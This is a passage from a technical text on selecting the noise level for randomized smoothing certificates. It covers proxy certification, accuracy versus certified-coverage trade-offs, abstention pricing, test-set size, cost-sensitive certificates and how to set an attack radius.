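This allowance depends strongly on r/σ. At τ = 5% and σ = 0.5, the error rate on clean images must be below 1.6% for r = 0.25, 0.41% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. Even if the proxy made no false approvals during calibration, showing that it meets these limits would take at least 62, 244 and about 1,200 images, respectively. For r = 0.5, lowering σ to 0.25 would raise the minimum to about 7,500 images, while raising σ to 1.0 would reduce the minimum to 62. A proxy therefore favours more noise than the full certificate does.

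The table shows the ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5 and τ = 5%, with 200 to 500 calibration images. The last column covers a fallback version that runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input.

| Radius r | Coverage of full certificate | Coverage of proxy | Approved by proxy without a certificate | Average network runs with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.29% | 829 |
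| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.25% | 1,042 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.26% | 1,512 |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 0% | – | – |

At r = 0.14, the proxy keeps most of the coverage with about one thirty-ninth of the computation. At r = 0.5 it loses nearly half of the coverage, and at r = 0.75 the calibration set is too small for it to approve anything. The fallback version covers 72.35% of images at r = 0.14, slightly more than the full certificate's 70.06%. The extra 2.29 points are exactly the images that the proxy approves without a certificate, so they are no improvement. At r = 0.5, the fallback saves only about a quarter of the runs.

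Calibrating with 20,000 noisy copies of each image takes more computation but works better at larger radii. For a vision transformer with a diffusion denoiser, it raised coverage at r = 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8%, compared with 68.4% for the full certificate. At r = 0.75, it raised coverage from 0% with the simple proxy to 38.9%. Each query still takes 51 runs.

The proxy's guarantee is weaker than CERTIFY's, which holds for each input separately. The proxy limits the rate of approved labels that an attack has changed, averaged over future inputs and possible calibration sets. Its guarantee covers attacked inputs, unlike that of Park and colleagues' calibrated vote-share predictor, but requires the original images to come from the same source as the calibration set. An attacker who can choose which images to attack may find a group with a much higher error rate.

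The errors are uneven across classes. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, about 12% of the approved cat and deer images lacked a real certificate, compared with about 4% of the approved horses and ships. A separate threshold for each class would reduce the imbalance but would need more calibration data. The paper recommends the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or choosing which inputs to certify fully. The method is poorly suited to gating inputs when a single changed label could do serious harm.

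The guarantee also does not limit how often an attacker can make the proxy reject an input. The Lipschitz bound provides a partial limit. At r = σ, if the attack does not change the label, an image that the proxy accepts 99.9% of the time when clean is still accepted at least 98.2% of the time under attack, while the rate for an image accepted 84% of the time may drop to 50%.

The paper also reports an attack on CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5. At r = 0.25, 27.8% of attacked images passed the proxy, compared with 29.6% of clean images in a separate run. At r = 0.5, the figures were 10.5% and 17.0%. Results under attack varied by four to six percentage points between runs, so even the larger drop is uncertain. The attack was designed to change the smoothed classifier's labels, and one designed to cause rejections might block more images.

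## How should accuracy, abstention and certified coverage be weighed?

The noise level that certifies the most inputs at r may lower clean accuracy far more than the extra certificates justify. In the CIFAR-10 results for CAT-RS, raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 increases certified accuracy at r = 1.75 by 1.4 percentage points but lowers clean accuracy by 19.1 points. A developer therefore has to measure both at every candidate σ and needs a rule for trading one against the other.

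### A procedure for choosing σ

1. Fix r, n and α before testing anything. The threat model sets r. If the deployed system will certify live inputs, n is the number of noisy copies it can afford per query.
2. Compute the sampling floor and discard every σ below it. With r = 0.75, 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the floor is 0.235, so σ = 0.25 only just survives.
3. Prepare a base classifier for each remaining candidate, by noise training or with a denoiser. For r = 0.75, candidates of 0.25, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.71 would cover the likely range more finely than the usual doublings.
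4. Certify the same held-out, labelled inputs at every σ, and store the vote counts for all classes.
5. Drop dominated candidates. A candidate is dominated if another has at least as much clean accuracy and certified accuracy at r, with no more abstentions, and does better on at least one of the three. Keep any candidate that loses by less than the sampling error.
6. Choose among the rest with one of the two decision rules below.
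7. Certify fresh inputs at the chosen σ and report those results.

The fourth step takes most of the time. At the 2019 speed, certifying 500 ImageNet images at four noise levels with 100,000 copies each takes about 61 hours. Screening with 10,000 copies takes six hours but puts small values of σ at a disadvantage. One way around this is to project certified accuracy for other values of n, as Cohen and colleagues did, by keeping the observed vote proportions and changing only the sample size in the Clopper–Pearson formula. This is good enough for dropping weak candidates, but the final figures need real votes.

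### What the stored votes are good for

The stored votes cover every target radius, as an invented image shows, with 100,000 noisy copies at each noise level and α = 0.001:

| σ | Votes for the correct class | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99,950 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 98,000 | 1.01 |
| 1.0 | 80,000 | 0.83 |

This image certifies at r = 0.75 with all three noise levels, at r = 0.8 with the two higher levels, and at r = 1.0 only with σ = 0.5. If the threat model changes, the developer recounts the images whose radius reaches the new r, without running the network again. The same file gives clean accuracy, coverage, the abstention rate of a certificate gate at any threshold, and accuracy for each class.

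Sun and colleagues propose a stricter way to compare models using stored vote shares. They call one model consistently better than another if, for every vote share between 0.5 and 1, more inputs reach that share under the first model. This test suits two training methods at the same σ, but comparisons across noise levels have to use radii.

### Two decision rules

The first rule maximizes clean accuracy subject to a minimum certified accuracy at r. It suits a developer who has to meet a fixed requirement. The second weighs the two by how often attacks happen:

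value = (1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · certified accuracy at r − cost of abstentions

where q is the share of inputs that an attacker has perturbed.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al.) reports CIFAR-10 results for a diffusion denoiser that illustrate the rules. Clean accuracy is 86.6% at σ = 0.25, 73.5% at σ = 0.5 and 48.0% at σ = 1.0. Certified accuracy at r = 0.75 is 35.3%, 38.2% and 25.2% respectively, so σ = 1.0 is ruled out because it is worse than both smaller values on both measures. The first rule selects σ = 0.25 if the required minimum certified accuracy is 30% and σ = 0.5 if it is 36%. No candidate meets a minimum of 40%.

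The weakness of this rule is that a small change in the minimum can have a large effect. Raising it from 35% to 36% lowers clean accuracy by 13 points, and few developers could justify choosing one of those numbers over the other. *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2018) does the reverse, maximizing robustness subject to a minimum accuracy on legitimate inputs, but the result can still change abruptly with the minimum. With these figures, requiring 75% clean accuracy selects σ = 0.25 and requiring 70% selects σ = 0.5.

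The second rule has no cliff, but it needs a value for q. Leaving abstentions aside for now, the larger σ wins when

q > clean gap / (clean gap + certified gap)

where the clean gap is the clean accuracy it loses and the certified gap is the certified accuracy it gains. At r = 0.75, moving from σ = 0.25 to 0.5 loses 13.12 points and gains 2.90, so the break-even is 13.12/16.02, or about 82%.

| Radius r | Certified, σ = 0.25 | Certified, σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.5 wins if q exceeds |
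|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 49.5% | never |
| 0.75 | 35.3% | 38.2% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 28.6% | 31% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 19.5% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 11.2% | 54% |

At r = 0.5, σ = 0.25 is better on both measures, so q does not matter. At r = 0.75, σ = 0.5 certifies more inputs, but it is the right choice only if most of the system's inputs are attacks. The break-even drops to 31% at r = 1.0 because σ = 0.25 certifies nothing beyond its sampling cap of 0.80. It rises again at larger radii because σ = 0.5 certifies fewer inputs for the same loss of 13 points.

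Hardly anyone knows q precisely. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted average to set the threshold of an attack detector, and derives lower bounds on accuracy for when q is unknown or has only a known upper limit. These bounds are simple for a smoothed classifier because certified accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy. If q is at most 10%, the worst case is q = 10%. If q could be anything, the worst case is that every input is attacked, and the rule reduces to picking the highest certified accuracy. At r = 0.75, this sacrifices 13 points of clean accuracy to gain only three points of certified accuracy.

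Attacked inputs may also matter more than ordinary ones. If a mistake on an attacked input does w times as much harm, the larger σ wins when

w · q/(1 − q) > clean gap / certified gap

Suppose 1% of inputs are attacked. At r = 1.0, σ = 0.5 is worth the loss of clean accuracy if a successful attack does more than about 45 times the harm of an ordinary mistake. At r = 0.75, the threshold is nearly 450 times. A successful attack on a photo-sorting app is unlikely to reach either threshold, while one on a system that controls entry to a building might reach both. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are improbable and their consequences mild.

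### When is it right to be pessimistic?

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, so the second rule counts every uncertified input as lost. This is nearly true if the classifier behaves like a linear one near the input, because an attack just beyond the certified radius then succeeds. The rule is also sensible if the attacker has plenty of time, a single failure does serious harm, and the developer can't replace the model when a better attack appears.

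In other cases the rule can give the wrong σ, because the certificate underestimates robustness by different amounts at different noise levels. Some of the images that σ = 0.25 cannot certify at r = 1.0 surely withstand attacks of that size. If the true accuracy under attack were 15% at σ = 0.25 and 28.6% at σ = 0.5, the break-even would rise from 31% to 49%. At r = 0.75, σ = 0.5 has a lead of less than three points in provable accuracy, and drawing more copies might erase it. Certificates at high noise levels can also underestimate robustness, as in the toy case with a class boundary on both sides.

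Accuracy under the strongest known attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because any attack that succeeds proves an input vulnerable (apart from sampling error in the votes). Cohen and colleagues attacked their smoothed classifier with 20 steps of gradient ascent, averaging over 1,000 noisy copies at each step. They caution that the attack maximized the average training loss, which is not quite the same as the attacker's goal of making another class win the vote. An attack this generic may leave the upper bound far too high, and Carlini and colleagues insist that a test is worth little unless the attack is adapted to the specific defence.

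The true accuracy under attack lies between the two bounds. At r = 0.75, we can be certain that σ = 0.5 is more robust only if some attack lowers the σ = 0.25 classifier's accuracy below 38.2%. If the best attack leaves it at 50%, we can't tell which noise level is more robust, and the 13-point advantage in clean accuracy is a good reason to prefer σ = 0.25.

The rule is too optimistic in assuming that attacked inputs resemble the test set. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker needs to get a particular image past the classifier, such as a photograph of their own face. But an attacker who can use any image will pick one without a certificate, and every noise level in the table leaves at least 40% of images uncertified. In that case, certified accuracy is a poor predictor of how often attacks succeed.

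### Pricing abstentions

Both accuracies in the formula already count an abstention as a failure. The last term should therefore include only how much worse an abstention is than a wrong label. If abstaining sends the input to a person who will probably get it right, this difference is negative and the term rewards abstention.

When the system uses a certificate gate, coverage determines how large the term is, because the gate rejects every input that isn't covered. A developer whose reviewers can handle 40% of the traffic needs coverage of at least 60% on ordinary inputs. Measuring coverage requires no labels, so the developer can keep doing it on live traffic. But coverage is a bad target by itself, because a classifier that always returns the same class has full coverage, given enough noisy copies. Coverage minus certified accuracy is the share of inputs on which a wrong label passes the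 gate.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, the system without a gate fails on 13.4% of clean images. With a gate, it fails to return a correct label on 43.0%, mostly because it refuses. If there are no attacks, the gate is therefore worth having only if a refusal does less than 31% as much harm as a wrong label (13.4/43.0). Attacks raise this limit surprisingly little. It is 34% when a tenth of inputs are attacked and 39% when half are, assuming that attacks succeed on every uncertified input without a gate and that the gate refuses every attacked input. Wrong labels that pass the gate would lower all three limits.

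A gate also changes when the higher noise level is the better choice. With a gate at r = 0.5, σ = 0.5 returns correct labels for about 7.6 percentage points fewer clean images than σ = 0.25. But an image needs a clean radius of 2r to be sure of passing the gate under attack, and σ = 0.5 correctly certifies 28.6 points more images at that radius. So σ = 0.5 is better once q exceeds 21%, whereas without a gate it is never better at this attack radius. The penalty for a refusal hardly affects this result if few wrong labels pass the gate, because nearly every failure is then a refusal at both noise levels and the penalty cancels out.

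It may be acceptable for a system to refuse a heavily altered input but not a barely altered one. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) builds this distinction into its measure of robust accuracy. An input fails if the system refuses any version of it within a fraction s of the attack radius, or if it accepts and mislabels any version within the full radius.

Under the two conditions given earlier for a gate at threshold t, the clean certified radius must be at least s·r + t to keep the gate open up to s·r, and above r − t to keep changed labels out. The two bounds are equal at t = (1 − s)r/2, which gives the smallest radius requirement of any threshold, (1 + s)r/2. The table applies this to r = 1.0, ignoring the small allowance for sampling error in the gate.

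| Refusals count as failures up to | Best gate threshold | Clean radius needed | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never) | 0.5 | 0.5 | **57.0%** | 49.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 35.3% | **38.2%** |
| 1.0 (always) | 0 (no gate) | 1.0 | 0% | **28.6%** |

The attack radius is the same in all three rows, so the best noise level changes only because abstentions are weighed differently.

### How many test inputs does the choice need?

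Many of the differences in results between noise levels are only a few percentage points, which a small test set can't reliably measure. If a share p of m test inputs is certified, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/m). For p near one half, that is 2.2 percentage points with 500 inputs, the usual number for ImageNet, and 0.5 points with 10,000, the full CIFAR-10 test set.

The error in the difference between two noise levels is even larger if each is tested on different inputs. For the 2.9-point gap at r = 0.75, it would be 3.0 points with 500 inputs per noise level and 0.7 points with 10,000. The 95% range for the break-even would run from 60% to no break-even at all with 500 inputs, and from about 76% to 89% with 10,000.

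Using the same inputs at every σ helps a lot, because most images certify at both noise levels or at neither and so contribute no noise to the comparison. Let b be the share certified only at the first noise level and c the share certified only at the second. The gap is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/m)

Published tables don't give b and c, but suppose they were 6.9% and 4.0%. The standard error with 500 inputs would then be 1.5 points, half the unpaired figure. Putting the gap two standard errors from zero would take about 520 inputs, compared with about 2,200 in each set if the test sets were separate.

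For a formal test, the developer can ignore every input on which the noise levels agree and calculate how often a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly. With 500 inputs and the shares above, the split would be about 35 to 20, and a fair coin would produce one at least that uneven about 6% of the time. This is suggestive, but not enough to justify giving up 13 points of clean accuracy.

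None of these errors includes differences between training runs. Sun and colleagues' paper on average certified radius contains two sets of CIFAR-10 results for Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, probably from different training settings. Certified accuracy at r = 0.5 is 45.7% in one set and 42.8% in the other, a bigger difference than many of the gaps between neighbouring noise levels. At r = 0.75 it is 34.0% and 32.5%, against 32.4% for σ = 0.25, so the lead of σ = 0.5 at that radius could come entirely from training differences. A developer who trains a separate network for each σ should train the leading candidates more than once. This problem does not arise with a pretrained denoiser and an unchanged classifier.

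Choosing σ and reporting its score on the same inputs biases that score upward, because the top candidate may score highest partly through luck. If three candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score exceeds their true score by 0.85 standard errors on average. With ten candidates, the average excess is 1.54 standard errors.

| Candidates compared | Average overstatement, 500 inputs | Average overstatement, 10,000 inputs |
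|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 0.8 points |

These are close to worst cases. Paired inputs reduce the bias by making the candidates' errors move together, and the bias is also smaller when one candidate has a clear lead, because it would have won without luck. The bias still matters for a fine grid of σ on 500 images, so the last step of the procedure uses fresh inputs. Fresh inputs also guard against a candidate meeting the first decision rule's required minimum by chance. A safer version of that rule requires a lower confidence limit on certified accuracy, measured on the fresh inputs, to exceed the minimum.

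Selecting σ can make the estimate of how many inputs will get a certificate too high. It does not weaken the certificates, because CERTIFY's failure probability holds for each input at whatever σ the developer fixed beforehand.

### When some mistakes matter more

Everything so far treats all wrong labels alike. Carlini and colleagues give malware detection as a case where this is wrong, because defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, adapt the certificate to such cases. The developer writes a cost matrix, with an entry for the harm of labelling class y as class k and a zero where the mistake is harmless. For a correctly classified input, the certificate then only has to rule out the harmful classes:

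R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_C))

where p_C is the largest vote share of any harmful class.

Suppose that at σ = 0.5 an image of a stop sign gets 70% of the votes for stop, 25% for give way and 5% for speed limit. The ordinary radius, computed against give way, is 0.30. If only a speed limit prediction counts as dangerous, the radius is 0.54, so the input passes at r = 0.5. An attack of that size might still change the prediction to give way, but not to speed limit.

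In practice, the procedure computes both this radius and the ordinary one and returns the larger. For this radius, it divides α among the vote shares it has to bound. Xin and colleagues prove that each radius fails with probability at most α. The larger of the two can fail slightly more often, with probability up to 1.5α if we add up the ways to fail. A user who needs the overall failure probability to stay within α can compute both radii at two thirds of α.

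The gain can be large when few mistakes matter. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, a network with plain Gaussian training certified 22.3% of images from a sensitive class when every mistake counted, and 50.4% when only mistaking them for one target class counted. Xin and colleagues also trained networks to enlarge the radii that matter most. This raised the two figures to 54.8% and 92.4%, and overall accuracy went up by about two points.

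With only two classes, the new certificate is no better than the old one, because the only possible mistake is the harmful one. Xin and colleagues' medical test is of this kind. It sorts images of skin lesions into benign and malignant, and a missed malignant lesion costs ten times as much as a false alarm. All the improvement there comes from training:

| Training | Accuracy | Malignant lesions found | Sensitive images certified at r = 0.5 |
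|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 82.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| SmoothMix | 83.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| MACER | 82.7% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| Cost-sensitive | 83.2% | 41.3% | 34.4% |

Overall accuracy is nearly the same in every row, although one classifier misses more than 99% of malignant lesions. Under either decision rule, that classifier would have scored as well as the others on overall clean accuracy. Even the best classifier misses more than half of malignant lesions, so none is fit to screen patients.

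Xin and colleagues kept σ at 0.5 in their main tests and did not use costs to choose it. The stored votes make that possible. For each input and each σ, the developer finds the harmful classes that the certificate fails to rule out at r and records the highest cost among them. (Xin and colleagues add these costs up, which overstates the harm, since an attack on one input can cause only one mistake at a time.) Averaging over the inputs gives a worst-case cost under attack, and the second rule becomes

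expected cost = (1 − q) · average cost on clean inputs + q · average worst-case cost at r

with the lowest value winning. If the input is already misclassified, its worst-case cost is the highest in its row of the matrix. Abstentions fit in as one more outcome with its own price. The result may well be a lower σ than overall accuracy would suggest if the class that matters is one of those that high noise wipes out first.

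## How far can one assumed radius be trusted?

Every recommendation for σ so far depends on r, and r is often the number with the least evidence behind it. Smoothing papers usually report certified accuracy at several round radii, such as 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and leave the choice of r to the reader. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that many defence papers assume the attacker must be stealthy and use a norm to approximate what a person would notice. An r chosen that way is a guess at how large a change a person would notice, measured with a norm that does not track human perception.

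It is better to start from what the attacker could do. A developer can apply plausible edits to sample images and measure the L2 norm of each change. The table lists these norms for some simple edits, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Edit | 32 × 32 image | 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|
| Turn one pixel from black to white | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Round every value to a whole brightness level (typical) | 0.06 | 0.44 |
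| Raise every value by one level | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| Raise every value by eight levels | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| Paint a black border, 1/32 of the image wide, on mid-grey | 9.6 | 67.5 |

A radius of 1.0 does not cover turning one pixel from black to white, because a colour pixel has three values and all three change. (The example from Cohen and colleagues of changing one pixel by 255 levels counts only one of them.) On a 224 × 224 image, it also excludes brightening the whole picture by one level out of 255, a change nobody would see. Yet it allows an attacker to change any 65,025 of the 150,528 values by one level each. Saving a resized image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds its values, and that rounding alone uses up most of a radius of 0.5.

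### Units and image size

Multiplying every input by a constant multiplies both r and σ by that constant and leaves the vote shares unchanged. Any units therefore work as long as r and σ share them. They sometimes end up in different units by mistake because most networks expect standardised inputs, with a mean subtracted and the result divided by a standard deviation of roughly 0.2.

Cohen and colleagues add noise before standardising the images, so their main results are in the original units. For one comparison on CIFAR-10, they followed a rival method's convention and divided the pixel values by 0.225 before adding noise, which makes every radius 4.4 times as large. A developer who took a radius of 0.5 from that comparison would have a guarantee of only 0.11 in the original units.

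Image size matters even more. Doubling the resolution doubles the L2 norm of the same visible change, so r has to grow in proportion to image width to cover it. The certified radius can double too if each 2 × 2 block of pixels is averaged (average pooling). Going from 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 ImageNet images multiplies r by seven, so r = 0.5 becomes 3.5. Most papers use the same few radii for both datasets, so their ImageNet certificates cover much fainter changes when an attack is spread over the whole picture.

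### Converting a per-pixel budget

Many threat models limit the L∞ norm of an attack, which is the largest change to any pixel value, instead of its L2 norm. The usual limit is 8/255, or eight brightness levels. If an attacker can change each of d pixel values by at most ε, the L2 norm of the attack is at most ε√d, so a certificate with r = ε√d covers every such attack.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so a budget of 8/255 gives r = 1.74. In the results given earlier, CAT-RS correctly certified 22.0% of images at r = 1.75 and Gaussian training certified 9.2%, both with σ = 1.0. So some images can be protected at this budget, but most are not.

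For ImageNet, the same budget gives r = 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, the sampling cap would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. Averaging 7 × 7 blocks would cut that noise to 0.46, which CIFAR-10 classifiers can handle, but it would also shrink the image to 32 × 32 pixels. The largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results is 3.0, where they certified 12% of images. That is slightly less than the 3.04 needed for a budget of 2/255.

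Could another kind of noise do better? Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, prove that it cannot do much better if the certificate uses only the vote share. They make two demands of a smoothing method:

- If a class has a vote share of at least 1/2 + s at some input, it must keep at least 1/2 everywhere within distance ε.
- For any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier must have vote shares that differ by at least ℓ between them.

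The second requirement rules out noise so strong that all inputs become indistinguishable. If s is small enough compared with ℓ, and both stay fixed as d grows, then ε can be at most of order 1/√d for L∞ attacks and of order 1 for L2 attacks. Gaussian noise already reaches both orders, so a better distribution could improve the radius only by a constant factor.

With Gaussian noise, two inputs that differ by 1 in a single coordinate stay distinguishable only if σ is of order 1 or less. An attacker who shifts all d coordinates by ε moves the input an L2 distance of ε√d. Noise of that strength can hide the move only if ε√d is also of order 1 or less. Yang and colleagues prove that this limit holds for every noise distribution, including ones that vary with the input.

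The theorem is compatible with the average-pooling construction, where the L2 radius keeps doubling as images grow, because average pooling doesn't meet the theorem's second requirement. That requirement applies even to two images that differ in only one pixel, and by design, average pooling gives up the ability to tell such images apart. Yang and colleagues call the requirement very mild, but an image classifier rarely needs this ability. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle for tasks where a single coordinate can decide the class, but a weaker one for photographs.

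In published results, certified accuracy drops to 14% at r = 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and to 12% at r = 3.0 on ImageNet, so the radius for similar accuracy roughly doubles, which is between staying constant and growing sevenfold. The comparison is rough because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and Cohen and colleagues tried no σ above 1.0 on it.

Certificates that use more than the vote share can avoid the limit. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues also estimate the vote share's gradient, or how fast it changes in each direction. The standard formula assumes that the vote share falls as steeply as possible along the attack. If the measured gradient is shallower or points in another direction, that worst case is impossible and the certified radius grows. They prove that adding all the higher derivatives could in principle make the certificate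 exact, except at inputs where no class has a majority. With the gradient alone, they report large gains for attacks confined to one colour channel. The gains for general L2 attacks are small, so the method changes the choice of σ very little for them.

### When the attacker controls only some features

In many systems, the attacker cannot change every input feature. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, for example, the attacker can set the destination port and the sizes of outgoing packets, but not the number of bytes the server sends back. The study adds noise only to the features the attacker controls directly, so the certificate covers changes to those features alone, and only they count towards the norm.

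The threat model allows a change of 0.05 to each controlled feature after rescaling, so r = 0.05√k for k such features. The last column gives the share of inputs correctly certified at that radius with σ = 0.25 for the language models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

| Dataset | Controlled features | r if all were controlled | r for controlled features | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 0.250 | 0.187 | 69.4%, 55.0% |
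| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 0.453 | 0.250 | 65.0%, 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 0.456 | 0.260 | 65.5%, 64.9% |

With the study's 200 noisy copies, the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.25 is 0.456. If the attacker could change every feature, r would almost equal this cap on two of the datasets, and the certificate would be lost if even one copy were classified differently. Leaving out the features the attacker can't change cuts r nearly in half.

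It is easy to forget to convert a per-feature budget into an L2 radius. If the budget is 0.05 per feature and a developer certifies at an L2 radius of 0.05, the certificate covers changes of only about 0.01 per feature when all features change together. On HIKARI-2021 with LLaMA3-8B, this mistake would make certified accuracy appear to be 81.7% instead of 65.0%.

Restricting noise to the controlled features also seemed to reduce abstentions. On CIC-IDS-2018 with LLaMA3-8B, the system abstained on 68% of inputs with noise on every feature and 8% with restricted noise. That difference accounts for most of the rise in certified accuracy at r = 0.05 reported earlier, from 4% to 76%. But both tests used a model trained with noise on the controlled features only, so noise on the others was new to it. When the model was trained with noise on every feature, certified accuracy under that noise rose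 from 4% to 57%, reducing the lead of restricted noise from 72 points to 19. With Qwen3-8B, the lead fell from 46 points to four. On HIKARI-2021 with LLaMA3-8B, noise on every feature did better, at 99% against 82%.

According to the study, most of the original gap therefore came from mismatched training. The results on RT-IoT2022 also depended on training. The figures in the table come from models trained with four noisy copies of each example. With two copies, certified accuracy at the converted radius was only 3.0% and 3.6%.

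How far the smaller r can be trusted depends on which features the study counts as controlled by the attacker. The study leaves out features that an attacker can influence only indirectly, such as average flow rates. But an attacker who sends larger packets may also change the average flow rate, and the certificate does not cover that change.

Yes-or-no features are a bigger problem. The study scales packet-header flags to 0 or 1, so switching one flag changes the input by an L2 distance of 1. It treats the certificate as conservative for flags because an attacker limited to 0.15 could not switch one, but a real attacker who controls the flags has no such limit. Covering one switched flag requires r of at least 1, which takes a σ of at least 0.55 with 200 copies.

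### What a wrong radius costs

The table uses Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results to show what happens when a developer picks the best σ for an assumed radius and the attacker turns out to be stronger or weaker. Each entry gives the certified accuracy in per cent at the true radius and, in brackets, how far this falls below the accuracy of the best σ for that radius.

| Assumed r | σ chosen | Clean accuracy | True r = 0.5 | True r = 1.0 | True r = 1.5 | True r = 2.0 |
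|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 (−37) | 0 (−29) | 0 (−19) |
| 1.0 or 1.5 | 0.5 | 57 | 46 (−3) | 37 | 29 | 0 (−19) |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 44 | 38 (−11) | 33 (−4) | 26 (−3) | 19 |

If the assumed r is too small, the chosen σ may certify no images at the true radius. Overestimating r lowers certified accuracy by at most 11 points in this table. A small underestimate may do little harm, because certified accuracy falls to zero only at the sampling cap, the largest radius that can be certified with a given σ and number of samples. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 certifies 25% of images at r = 0.75, seven points below the best σ, and none at r = 1.0.

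Overestimating r lowers accuracy more with better classifiers. For a diffusion denoiser on CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 is the best level for r = 2.0. If the true radius is 0.5, certified accuracy is 25 points lower with σ = 1.0 than with σ = 0.25, and clean accuracy is 39 points lower. With the noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks of 2019, certified accuracy at r = 0.5 was only nine points lower with σ = 1.0 than with the best level.

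A developer who is unsure of r can weigh the two errors by their probabilities. For example, if the true radius on ImageNet is either 0.5 or 1.0, choosing σ = 0.5 over σ = 0.25 loses three points of certified accuracy at r = 0.5 and gains 37 at r = 1.0. If only certified accuracy matters, σ = 0.5 is the better choice once the chance of r = 1.0 exceeds 7.5%.

But σ = 0.5 also lowers clean accuracy by ten points. Under the weighted rule from the previous section, it is the better choice only if the chance of r = 1.0 exceeds 32.5% when half of all inputs are attacks, or 82.5% when a quarter are. If fewer than about a fifth are attacks, σ = 0.25 is better even when r is certainly 1.0. The advice to err on the high side therefore suits systems that are attacked often or where a successful attack is unusually harmful. Combining several noise levels is another way to hedge.

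### Attacks beyond the certificate

A zero in the table means that no proof exists at that radius, but the classifier may still resist many attacks there. Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 by attacking each correctly classified image that had a certificate. They succeeded on 17% of images when searching within 1.5 times each image's certified radius, and on 53% within twice that radius.

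These are lower bounds on the share of vulnerable images, because the attack did not directly target the vote and the paper leaves stronger attacks to others. Some of the surviving images probably had nearly unanimous votes, so their certified radii stop at the sampling cap however robust they are. The results suggest that a modest underestimate of r can remove the guarantee but still leave many images safe from a simple attack.

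Similar evidence comes from networks without smoothing. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) measures how rare successful attacks are among perturbations of a given size. Training a network against L2 attacks of one size also made it more robust to much larger ones. Ordinary accuracy under attack did not show this, because at large radii it was close to zero with or without the training.

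### Rankings that change with the radius

A single r can also make the wrong model look best. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that commonly used thresholds give contradictory rankings of classifiers on CIFAR-10. It recommends plotting robustness across all thresholds. In its plots, the curves for different classifiers cross several times under both the L2 and the L∞ norm.

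*GREAT Score* (2023) reports a milder effect from changing the radius. It ranks CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a strong standard attack, once at radius 0.3 and once at 0.7. The two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean identical order.

The ranking of noise levels is much less stable than that. In the ImageNet table above, the order from best to worst is 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 at r = 0.5, but 0.5, 1.0, 0.25 at r = 1.0, a rank correlation of −0.5. Three noise levels give only a crude estimate, but the change in order is not due to chance, because each σ has its own maximum certifiable radius. A developer choosing σ should therefore compare certified accuracy over the whole plausible range of r, which can be computed from the stored votes without more sampling.

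### Attackers who ignore the norm

Gilmer and colleagues object to small-perturbation threat models in general. They sort attackers by what limits them. Some must make changes that nobody can detect, others only need to preserve the content or submit something that doesn't look suspicious, and some can submit anything. Only the first limit resembles a small norm ball, and they argue that researchers who study that restriction for security reasons should give at least one realistic example.

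Most of their own examples suggest the opposite. In one, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the video. The viewers want the stream to work and will put up with cropping, an added background or a re-filmed television screen. The thin black border in the first table has an L2 norm of 67.5 on a mid-grey 224 × 224 image, more than 20 times the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, so no choice of σ will produce a useful certificate against it.

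An attacker may also change several kinds of input together. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* considers safety filters that judge an image and a text as a pair, where each may be harmless alone. The paper proves that separate certificates do not combine, because an attack can stay within the certified limits for both the image and the text and still change the decision.

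Suppose an image's vote share of 90% at σ = 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.64 as long as the text stays the same. If a small edit to the text lowers the vote share to 75%, the radius drops to 0.34. The paper's solution is a joint certificate with one budget for the text and another for the image. A larger text budget can only reduce the certified image radius, so choosing σ for the image also requires deciding how much the attacker may change the text.

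### When the true label changes inside the radius

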